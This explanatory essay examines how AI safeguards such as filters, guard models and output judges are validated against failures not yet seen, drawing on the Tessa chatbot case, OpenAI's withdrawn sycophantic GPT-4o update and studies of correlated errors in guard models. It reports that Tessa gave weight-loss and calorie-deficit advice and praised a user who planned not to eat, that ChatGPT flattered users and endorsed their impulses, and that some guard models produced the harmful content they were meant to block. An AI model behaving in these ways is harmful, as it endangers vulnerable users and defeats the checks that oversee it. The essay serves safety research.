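# Validating deployed AI safeguards against failures not yet observed

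## What safeguards are, how they are tested and what "not yet observed" means

A safeguard on an AI system is a component that checks the system's inputs or outputs and blocks, changes or escalates those it classifies as harmful. Chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate text, commonly have several. Developers add safeguards because training alone does not reliably keep a model from giving dangerous advice, and because they can change a safeguard without retraining the model. Before release, they test safeguards on examples of harm that someone has recorded or imagined. People then use the system in new and unforeseen ways. How far good test results carry over to those uses is an unsolved problem, and a pressing one where a single bad reply can hurt the person who reads it.

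### Where safeguards sit

An input filter first checks whether a user's message may reach the model. The filter may be a list of forbidden words and patterns, or it may be a guard model, which is a trained model that scores conversations as safe or unsafe. If the message passes, the model receives it together with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions on what to refuse. These instructions are weaker than a filter because nothing forces the model to follow them. The model then drafts a reply, and an output check examines the draft before the user sees it. If the draft fails, the system sends a stock refusal instead. Some systems also escalate by passing the conversation to a person.

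*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safeguards against deliberate attacks, counts an attack as successful only if the safeguard allows the exchange and the reply is harmful. The same test can be applied to accidents. ChatGPT has several layers of safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company trains the model to steer people who mention self-harm towards help, runs classifiers that block replies which break its rules, and has a small team review conversations in which users plan to hurt others. In 2026 it added short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation into the next because, as OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains, a request can look harmless until one knows what the same person wrote earlier.

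### Validating a safeguard, as opposed to building one

Developers build a safeguard by writing its rules, choosing its model and setting the score at which it blocks. Validation means showing that the finished safeguard does its job. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, defines validation as confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use, a definition taken from an international quality standard. Because the use must be specific, a filter that works well on a shopping assistant still has to be tested for people with eating disorders before it counts as validated for them.

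*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out five steps. Developers state what the safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards they plan to use, gather evidence that these work, plan regular reassessment, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The institute wrote the steps to address deliberate misuse, but they apply equally well to users who mean no harm. Testing belongs only to the third step, and developers need the first step to know what the tests should show.

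NIST asks for test sets that represent expected conditions of use and for systems that limit harm in unexpected settings. Developers can collect examples of expected use, but they have no comparable way to collect examples of unexpected settings.

### Recall, false positives and the mix of cases

Suppose a mental-health service receives 10,000 messages, 200 of them from people in crisis. Its filter flags 198 of the 200. The filter's recall, the share of harmful cases it catches, is 99%, and its miss rate, the share it lets through, is 1%. The filter also flags 78 of the 9,800 ordinary messages, a false positive rate of 0.8%. Staff therefore get 276 alerts, 72% of which are for messages from people in crisis.

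The rates come from a real crisis filter made by Verily. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Verily, measured them in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*. They used 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises, and 99% of the alerts were real. The drop to 72% comes entirely from the assumption that only 2% of messages in real use are crises. A system's use distribution is the mix of inputs it receives in real use, and test sets seldom match it. On a second set of messages, the filter's false positive rate was 14%, which would give the imaginary service about 1,380 false alerts alongside 196 real ones.

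Recall might seem safe from this problem, since it counts only harmful cases. But harmful cases also come in kinds. If a filter catches a share *r*ₖ of the cases of kind *k*, and that kind makes up a share *w*ₖ of all harmful cases, then

recall = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + *w*₃*r*₃ + …

A filter that catches 92% of one kind of harm and 10% of another has a recall of 51% on an even mix. If the test set has nineteen cases of the easy kind for every hard one, the same filter's recall is 88%. A similar effect probably explains the results for OpenAI's general-purpose moderation model, which Nelson and colleagues ran for comparison. Its recall was 42% on the Verily messages, which covered abuse, neglect, psychosis and other crises, and 88% on the second set, which concentrated on suicide and self-harm. Within the Verily set, its recall on single kinds of crisis ranged from 10% to 92%. A kind of harm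 with no cases in the test set has no effect on the measured recall, however common it is in use.

A separate problem arises when inputs are out-of-distribution for a safeguard's model, meaning that they differ from its training data in a way that matters to its judgement. The catch rates *r*ₖ may then fall, and reweighting old results will not reveal the drop. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on 1,300 prompts from published collections but 33.8% on 145 prompts that the researchers wrote themselves. They suspect that the model had overfitted to the published prompts. The new prompts were also subtler, with the harmful request set in a plausible professional context, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop.

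Sometimes the message stays the same and only the text around it changes. Many chatbots look up documents and paste them in beside the user's query. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding these documents changed input filters' verdicts in 3% to 24% of cases, depending on the filter, mostly for the worse. OpenAI also acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in very long conversations than in short ones.

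### Tessa

Tessa was a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders in women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk but did not have one. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes its design, which consisted of an introduction and eight conversations on body image, with replies that the researchers wrote in advance. Tessa ran on the platform of a company then called X2AI and later Cass.

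Over six months, the researchers reviewed 52,129 comments from 2,409 users, together with the chatbot's replies. The most common problem was that users wrote things the script did not cover. When Tessa asked for a small healthy eating goal, one user typed "Don't eat", and the scripted reply told the user to "take a moment to pat yourself on the back". The researchers rewrote such replies. They found only a few minor errors in the 26,305 lines of user comments they reviewed from 10 March 2020 onwards.

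That was reasonable evidence for a scripted chatbot among the women it was written for. Both the chatbot and its audience then changed. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass added a feature that year that let the chatbot generate new answers. Cass's chief executive said that NEDA's contract covered the change, but NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told the charity and that it would have refused. In March 2023 NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the helpline and move towards Tessa as an automated resource. It later denied that it had meant Tessa to replace the helpline. Either way, people who already had eating disorders were now more likely to talk to Tessa.

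At the end of May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, tried the chatbot Tessa and published its replies. It told her she could lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. The psychologist Alexis Conason got much the same answer, which The Washington Times (2023) printed. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May.

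The accounts disagree about which part of the system produced the advice. The generative feature is the more likely source, since Tessa's designers say they scripted no such advice and Cass confirms that the feature was running. But *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* notes that the scripted version already used a proprietary AI algorithm to choose among replies, and argues that "rule-based" was never quite the right description.

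### The safety layer that Reddy and Reddy designed

*Preventing Another Tessa* (Reddy and Reddy, 2025) treats Tessa as a scripted chatbot throughout, which is hard to reconcile with Cass's account. Its proposed remedy applies either way, because it checks replies however they were produced. The remedy combines the layers described above. A strict system prompt forbids weight-loss advice, calorie targets, weigh-ins and similar content. A keyword gate searches the user's message for phrases such as "lose weight" and for numbers followed by "calories". A language model acting as input judge then rates the message for risk. A high score blocks the message, a low score lets it through, and a score in between leads to review or a clarifying question. An output judge rates the draft reply in the same way. The system refers signs of crisis to a human.

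Two extra model calls for every message take time and money, so Reddy and Reddy also propose a version in which the model writes its answer and then, in the same response, a verdict on that answer in a fixed format. Software discards the answer if the verdict is "unsafe" or if it cannot read the verdict. Engineers call a system that withholds the answer when in doubt "fail-closed".

To test the design, Reddy and Reddy had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write 100 prompts for an eating-disorder chatbot and removed near-duplicates. Fifty were harmful requests for dieting advice or other unsafe content, sometimes made through euphemism, disguised spelling or indirect questions. The other fifty were about coping, treatment and general wellness. Google's Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, wrote all the replies.

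| Set-up | Harmful prompts blocked, of 50 | Tokens (units of text) processed, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Generic instructions only | 2 | 1.0 |
| Strict system prompt | 11 | 1.4 |
| Keyword gate | 26 | 1.0 |
| Input judge | 50 (47 in the paper's text) | 2.1 |
| Output judge | 50 | 2.1 |
| Single call with verdict | 50 | 1.5 |

The discrepancy over the input judge affects a conclusion drawn from the experiment. According to the text, three harmful prompts got past this judge because the danger was visible only in the replies, so a check on the finished reply is essential for full recall. If the correct figure is 50, the two judges tied and the experiment does not support that conclusion.

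Gemma 2 2B, a small model, also judged its own responses. This goes against the design's own recommendation, because a model that does not treat advice as harmful when writing it may also pass it when judging. Reddy and Reddy chose this setup because they had limited computing power and wanted a reproducible test, and they list the risk among their limitations. No such errors were apparent on these prompts. Under a strict system prompt, the model failed to refuse 39 of the 50 harmful requests, but it flagged all 39 failures when judging. However, most of the prompts were clear-cut, and correlated errors would show up first on unclear ones.

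A larger gap is that the paper doesn't report how many of the fifty safe prompts each set-up flagged, although the researchers recorded this. A filter that blocked every message would also have scored 50 out of 50. False alarms are a problem in this field. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, tested a later safety layer for mental-health chatbots that applies rules settled by two clinicians and blocks anything uncertain by default. They tried it on 500 prompts that sound risky but that most of a panel of guard models had rated harmless. After the rules and the prompt that applies them were revised, the share of replies blocked rose from 6.0% to 16.0%. For comparison, they had a language model judge replies directly using the same rules. It judged that 55 of 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource still needed one.

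Reddy and Reddy say they designed the layer for the failures seen in the Tessa case and left out deliberate attacks, and that their prototype lacks the crisis detection and the hand-over to a human that the full design calls for. Within that scope, the test makes it plausible that an output check would have stopped the reply Maxwell received, but 50 successes in 50 are still consistent with a true miss rate of several per cent. In the abstract, they call such checks "sufficient to prevent 'another Tessa'", a stronger claim that is true only if the next failure resembles those in the Tessa case.

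### Three meanings of "unseen"

Whether the next failure will resemble the last depends on what "not yet observed" means. A failure mode is a kind of failure, not a single instance. It is listed if the people responsible for the safeguard have a record of it or a test for it, and unlisted if they have neither.

In the mildest sense, an "unseen" failure is a new instance of a listed failure mode, such as when a user asks for a calorie target in words no tester has tried. Reddy and Reddy's fifty harmful prompts were of this kind, and more are easy to produce. Safeguards can still fail badly on such prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B's performance collapsed on newly written ones.

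A rare failure also belongs to a listed kind, but it happens too seldom to have appeared in testing. In VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023), NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Tessa had gone "off messaging" in 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages. She said this happened during a surge of traffic, which she blamed on people trying to trick the chatbot. At that rate, a tester who read 100 replies would have had about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Outsiders cannot check the figure, and Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong* reports Maxwell's remark that nobody outside could tell how many users had received such advice.

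An unlisted failure mode is missing from the tests because nobody responsible thought of it or wrote it down. Praise for a user who planned not to eat was probably an unlisted failure mode until Chan and colleagues began to read transcripts. More capable systems also produce unlisted failures. OpenAI reported in 2026 that limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods had revealed unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed. A larger sample of the old test cases would not have revealed this behaviour, because those cases tested for other things.

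Whether a failure counts as listed or unlisted depends on how broadly the failure mode is defined. In October 2022 a director of another eating-disorder charity sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa urged her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones, and the wording was quickly removed from the chatbot. The failure mode was therefore on NEDA's list seven months before Maxwell's conversation if it is defined as "diet advice", but not if it is defined as "calorie targets". Thompson evidently used a narrow definition, since she told VentureBeat that among 5,289 users "we hadn't seen anything like that".

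Her "we" also raises the question of who has not observed a failure. Cass's chief executive told Michigan Public about another incident in early 2023, in which the generative feature gave an answer outside NEDA's guidelines. He said NEDA had reported it. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant. A supplier, or one employee of a charity, can therefore have a record of a failure that the people in charge do not know about.

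The same thing happens inside a single company. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company's published rules for the model discouraged the behaviour. But OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that no test in its release process measured it. Sycophancy was therefore an unlisted failure mode for those tests. The results of the existing tests looked good, and the users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

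One of Tessa's recorded failures is still easy to miss. In January 2022, Chan and colleagues published an exchange in which a user answered the chatbot's question with "Don't eat" and the chatbot congratulated them. Reddy and Reddy worked from press reports of the 2023 incident and do not cite that paper. Every harmful prompt in their test is a request for unsafe content, whereas this user was answering a question. A search for calorie figures and dieting phrases would find nothing objectionable in the chatbot's reply. A language-model judge might flag the reply, but the published test does not include an exchange of this kind.

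## The argument that tests speak only for failures already listed

Because Reddy and Reddy tested only requests for unsafe content, their safety layer's perfect score is little evidence about failures like Tessa's misplaced praise. The reasoning applies to any test of a safeguard, and it has four steps:

1. Every test item comes from a failure that someone has recorded or imagined.
2. A pass supports claims about cases like those in the test.
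3. An unlisted failure mode may differ from those cases in ways that matter to the safeguard.
4. So a pass alone does not support claims about unlisted failure modes.

Step 1 also applies when a computer generates a million random inputs that nobody thought of one by one, because a person still has to write the generator and decide which responses count as failures. Any response that person did not think to count as a failure will pass, however many inputs the computer generates.

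Step 2 holds for ordinary software too. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) review research on using several different programs to do the same job. They point out that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that the usual statistical methods cannot predict reliability in one environment from results in another.

Step 3 claims only that an unlisted failure mode *may* differ from the listed ones, which is enough because nobody can inspect the unlisted modes to rule out a difference. Developers cannot expect to complete the list either. Kroll and Berzins (2022) observe in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that a real physical environment usually has an unbounded set of possible events, and that no practical data set covers them all. Which differences matter depends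 on the safeguard. For example, a misspelt word can get past a keyword gate, but a language model may still recognise it.

Testers can check a safeguard against more than the failures already seen. They can write prompts for harms that have never happened, and they can try a safeguard on a known kind of failure that its builders kept out of its training. Sometimes they can catch errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave language models pairs of opposite claims, such as that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. A model that accepts both claims is wrong about one of them, and the tester needn't know which. Knowing how a system works can also rule out some failures. A chatbot that can only send lines from a fixed script will never invent a diet plan, although it may send a kind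 remark at the wrong moment.

The defensible version of the argument is that passing a test is evidence about an unlisted failure mode only to the extent that there is a separate reason to expect the safeguard to treat that mode like the ones tested. A developer might look for that reason in what guard models learn, the work of people who search for new failures, the use of several layers of safeguards, or a mathematical proof.

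### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, is a good test case for the argument. OpenAI was testing a whole model rather than a filter, but it still had to judge from good test results whether the update was safe to release.

OpenAI describes four kinds of checks. Offline evaluations are fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations can block a release, and at the time they dealt mostly with malicious users and with questions about suicide and health. In-house experts chat freely with each new model. An A/B test gives the model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with reactions to the existing version.

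The update did well in the offline evaluations and the user trial, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Nobody had asked the experts who felt uneasy about the model to look for it either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

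The user trial may have been misleading, because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added as a training reward. OpenAI acknowledges that such ratings can favour agreeable replies. A flattering model would therefore tend to score better in the trial, so a pass was weak evidence at best. OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the training signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

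The experts' unease counts against the strong version of the argument, since they noticed something that no test item covered. But their impression was vague, and the company went with its good numbers instead. It now calls that the wrong decision and has promised to block releases on qualitative grounds even when the user trial looks good. It is hard to judge from one case how much weight such impressions deserve, especially since accounts of failures mention the uneasy testers, while nobody publishes accounts of updates that felt slightly off and turned out fine.

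OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear from early use. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy, but these don't cover other failures, and the company acknowledges that its "evals won't catch everything."

### Whether guard models learn harm in general

Developers train a guard model on many examples, rather than giving it a list of forbidden phrases, in the hope that it will learn what harmful requests have in common. If it does, a model that scores well on known examples should also do well on new ones, including new kinds.

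The collapse of Qwen3Guard-8B on new prompts suggests that this can fail badly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Richard Young's November 2025 comparison of ten guard models, also reports a more hopeful-looking result. The accuracy of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points between the published prompts and the new ones, and Young suggests choosing guard models by how well they generalise, with overall accuracy second. But this model's accuracy on the published prompts was only 56.2%, so it had much less room to fall.

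The comparison has another complication. Harmless prompts made up about 38% of the published set and 7% of the new one. A permissive model, which lets most things through, therefore scores higher on the published set without being any better there at recognising harm. The paper's totals allow a rough estimate for the harmful prompts alone:

| Guard model | All prompts, published → new | Harmful prompts only (estimated), published → new |
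|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 91% → 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 85% → 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 50% → 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 22% → 20% |

LlamaGuard's apparent 26-point loss almost disappears because it missed most harmful prompts in both sets, but the two strongest models' losses remain.

Overfitting would explain those losses. A model that has learned the style of the published collections, or has seen their prompts in training, will do well on them and badly elsewhere. The new set has only 145 prompts, so the margin of error is about 8 points, which could account for Granite's drop but is far too small to account for Qwen's. The origin of the prompts matters more than the sample size. Young wrote them for the study and acknowledges a possible bias towards attacks expected to succeed, and hard prompts would lower a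 model's score even if it had not overfitted.

Qwen3Guard ranked first on the published prompts but only fifth of nine on the new ones. This change in ranking may be better evidence of overfitting, but it could also reflect how readily each model flags prompts. The two models that did best on the new prompts also wrongly flagged about a third of all harmless prompts, and a model that flags prompts readily will do well on a set that is 93% harmful. Young concedes that the study cannot prove that the models had seen the published prompts in training.

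Guard models probably learn something broader than their training examples, since Qwen3Guard still caught about 30% of the new harmful prompts. But its 91% score on published prompts did not indicate how much broader. The new prompts mostly presented familiar harms in unfamiliar settings, and an unlisted failure mode could be further from the training data than those prompts were.

### What red teams find

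Red teams, who attack a system to find its faults, are free to try anything, so they can discover failure modes that nobody had listed. Researchers who run a large enough test can too. Young set out to measure how often guard models misjudge prompts and also found a different and worse kind of failure. Two models sometimes answered prompts instead of classifying them, producing the content they were meant to block. An automated count put this at 13.6% of responses for Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the model that had seemed to generalise best.

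Discoveries like this are valuable, and structured methods of imagining failures can produce more of them. Each one adds to the list of known failures without showing how much is still missing. Developers can now test whether guard models answer prompts, and OpenAI can now test for sycophancy, but passing either test does not rebut the argument, because both failures are already on the list.

Experience with ordinary software suggests caution about drawing conclusions when red teams stop finding new failures. Littlewood and colleagues explain that debugging removes the most frequent faults first, because those show up first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them improves the program less. In one large collection of problem reports from IBM systems, the rarest faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation, and they made up a third of the faults found.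 When red teams stop finding new failures, it may therefore be because only rare ones remain, or because the testers have run out of ideas.

When a developer changes a safeguard to fix a failure found by a red team, the change can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and colleagues note that there is no limit to the damage a bad repair can do, and that the cautious course is to treat the repaired program as a new one. On that view, tests passed before the repair provide little evidence about the repaired safeguard.

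### Layers that miss the same cases

When a chatbot has several safeguards, one layer may catch a failure that the designers of another did not foresee. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) shows how much this protection depends on whether the layers fail independently. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they all fail in exactly the same conditions.

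Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what happens in between. Imagine every program that developers might write for a given task, and let θ(*x*) be the share of them that fail on input *x*. This share is the input's difficulty. A randomly chosen program fails on a random input with probability *p*, which is the average of θ over all inputs. Now suppose that two teams each write a program without any contact. On a particular input *x*, both programs fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs that the system will meet gives

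P(both fail) = average of θ(*x*)² = *p*² + variance of θ

The first term is what the result would be if the programs failed independently. The variance is positive unless all inputs are equally difficult, so the programs tend to fail together even though the teams never spoke. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, which makes the other program more likely to fail too.

Suppose that a chatbot has two layers and each misses 5% of harmful cases. How often both miss depends on how the difficulty is spread:

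| Harmful cases | Variance of difficulty | Both layers miss |
|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 0 | 0.25% |
| One in ten is hard, and each layer misses half of the hard ones | 0.0225 | 2.5% |
| One in twenty defeats every layer, and the rest defeat none | 0.0475 | 5% |

In the bottom row, the second layer adds no protection. A test that reports only each layer's own miss rate gives the same results in all three situations.

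Knight and Leveson (1986) looked for this effect in real programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program, without conferring, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently, and eight programs failed together on two tests.

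Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. At least two considered only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. The specification did not cause either mistake.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result concerned one small program and did not make multiple versions useless. In their data, according to Littlewood and colleagues, systems that took the majority answer of three of the programs were on average about ten times as reliable as a single program, although some trios did considerably worse than some single programs. A developer who adds a layer can therefore expect an improvement but cannot calculate its size by multiplying miss rates. That calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, and Butler and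 Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify this assumption for systems that must almost never fail.

Language models share errors at least as readily as students do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers how the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would predict fewer than one. Statistically, the nine were equivalent to about two independent judges. Difficulty that people share, measured by how much they disagree about a pair, explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall from nine independent judges, or 13.5% with a finer grouping. Cases that are hard for every model are therefore often not the ones people find hard, so a developer can't find the shared blind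 spots just by looking for difficult cases.

For a system with three or more layers, the developer also has to count the cases that get past all of them, because measuring the overlap between pairs of models can underestimate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%). The best prediction from the correlations between pairs was 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but Chen found a similar gap between the predicted and actual rates on programming tasks.

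Buying the layers from different companies seems an obvious remedy. Gorbett and colleagues tested it with 15 openly available models, whose judgements they read from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the judgements, it rose slightly. The formula they use is

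P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where ρ is the correlation. For two layers that each miss 5%, it gives 2.0% at a correlation of 0.36 and 1.5% at 0.26. Both figures are far above the 0.25% that independence would give. At miss rates this low, however, most of the joint failures come from the correlation, so variety is worth relatively more for good safeguards than for the error-prone models in this experiment. Unfortunately, good models also tend to be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

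Some of this evidence is less discouraging for safeguards than it first appears. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This last figure is more relevant to safeguards in which any layer can block a reply without a vote, because a harmful reply then gets through only when every layer misses it. The drawback is that a false alarm from any layer blocks a harmless reply.

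Unlike these experiments, Young's used safeguards, and 291 of its 1,445 prompts defeated at least seven of the ten guard models. If the models had failed independently, each at its own error rate on harmful prompts, only about 140 prompts would have defeated that many. The new prompts can't fully explain this, since there were only 145 of them.

All these figures come from questions with known answers. Dung and Mai tried to work out by reasoning whether layers would also share failures that nobody has seen. They took seven methods of making AI systems safe, mostly through training, and asked which of seven adverse conditions could defeat each one. Three methods that fit easily into current practice shared almost all their weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on an AI's ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Six of the seven methods could fail if a system behaved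 well in training but generalised from it in dangerous ways. These results are Dung and Mai's own judgements, which they call exploratory, and they left out filters and monitoring. Still, the most widely shared weakness concerns behaviour in situations that training did not cover, where one would expect many unlisted failures.

A more direct reason to expect layers to share unlisted failures is that the same people usually design all the layers from the same list. Reddy and Reddy's system prompt, keyword gate and judges all reflect one account of what went wrong with Tessa, and a danger missing from that account is likely to be missing from every layer's instructions. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, that danger may be difficult for all the layers at once. Even if the layers rarely miss the same listed failures, they could still all miss this one.

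The remedy is to use layers that work by different methods. Littlewood and colleagues describe an extension of the model in which two teams must use different methods, so each input has a separate difficulty for each method. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. In that case, the pair does better than independence would predict. A keyword gate and a language model may come closer to this than two language models do, and a human reader who has never seen the list may come closer still.

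### What a proof covers

Unlike a test, a mathematical proof can cover every input of a stated kind, including inputs nobody has thought of. For instance, a programmer could prove that a filter never passes a reply in which the word "calories" follows a number, and the proof would hold for every reply any model ever writes. It would still hold if the filter passed Tessa's misplaced praise, which contains no such phrase.

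Kroll and Berzins distinguish verification, which compares a system's behaviour with its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification captures what the people concerned actually want. A proof is a form of verification, but it can obscure the difference between the two. Dung and Mai similarly argue that a mathematical guarantee of safety may rest on a definition too narrow to exclude every catastrophe.

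Developers of trained models seldom write down in full how the model should behave. They leave most of it implicit in the training data, so it is unclear what a proof should compare the model with. Kroll and Berzins describe a partial solution, in which engineers set bounds on what the system may do and prove that it stays within them. The guarantee is strong, but it depends on what "safe" means for the system and on assumptions that are hard to check and may stop being true.

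Proofs would remove some failures that testing misses. The students' errors in Knight and Leveson's experiment were departures from a sound specification, and a successful proof of correctness would have exposed them. A proof would not expose a requirement that nobody wrote down, because a system can meet its specification and still do harm. Boeing had to weigh these two kinds of error when it designed the software for its 777 airliner. Littlewood and colleagues report that it decided against having separate teams write different versions, because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between the software engineers and the system engineers. Boeing regarded that communication as an important defence against errors in the requirements.

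## How much a run of passed tests can prove about rare failures

Neither tests nor proofs can catch a breach of a requirement that nobody wrote down, but tests are more informative about failure modes that developers have listed. Passing every test doesn't prove that a listed failure never happens, but if the tests resemble real use, developers can calculate how often it might still happen.

### What a perfect score proves

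Suppose that a safeguard misses a share *p* of harmful cases, and that a tester picks *n* cases at random from those it will meet in use. The chance that it catches any one case is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it catches all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the miss rate, the less likely a perfect score becomes. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with one, the tester asks which value of *p* would produce a perfect score only 5% of the time:

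(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This value is the 95% upper limit on the miss rate. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is close to 3/*n* when *n* is more than about 30. This shortcut is often called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication of an operation.

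| Tests passed, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | 99% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.015% |

The safety layer that Reddy and Reddy designed after the Tessa case blocked all 50 harmful prompts it was tested on, but up to 5.8% of such prompts may still get through. At that rate, a service that receives 200 messages from people in crisis would miss about 12. If the layer had let through one of the 50 prompts, the upper limit would have been 9.1%.

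A developer who wants to show that a safeguard misses fewer than 1 case in 10,000 needs about 30,000 passes and no failures. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from the international safety standard IEC 61508 that gives the same figure. A computer can run 30,000 prompts through a guard model quickly, but realistic prompts are hard to get. If 2% of a service's messages are harmful, someone has to go through about 1.5 million messages to find 30,000 harmful ones, and can't rely on the safeguard under test to pick them out. A language model could write the prompts instead, but if it produces thousands of variations on a few ideas, the tests won't be independent.

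The limit also applies only to the mix as a whole. If 30 of the 30,000 cases concern one kind of harm, the limit for that kind is 9.5%.

The 95% means that a safeguard with a miss rate above the limit would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the true miss rate lies below the limit. A claimed failure rate means little without its confidence level. Littlewood (2007) points out in *Limits to Dependability Assurance* that the same result supports many different claims. After 4,602 tests without a failure, a tester can claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence, below 1 in 2,000 with 90% confidence, or below about 1 in 6,700 with 50% confidence.

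The upper limit is also not a best guess at the failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen out of caution can mislead people who use them in later calculations. For example, a developer might compare two safeguards, one that passed all 50 of its tests and another that passed all 500. Their upper limits are 5.8% and 0.6%, but the difference reflects only the amount of testing.

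### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether any available method could show that software meets the most demanding safety requirements. Their best-known example is the rule that critical systems on airliners should fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

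Suppose that a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and that the tester began with no opinion about its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini show that the probability of it running for another *t* hours without failing is then

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a program runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. For an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure, the tester needs to have seen a billion already, which would take about 114,000 years. A tester with good reason to trust the program from the start needs less evidence. But a tester who runs it for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million more without a failure must more or less believe before testing begins that the program can run that long.

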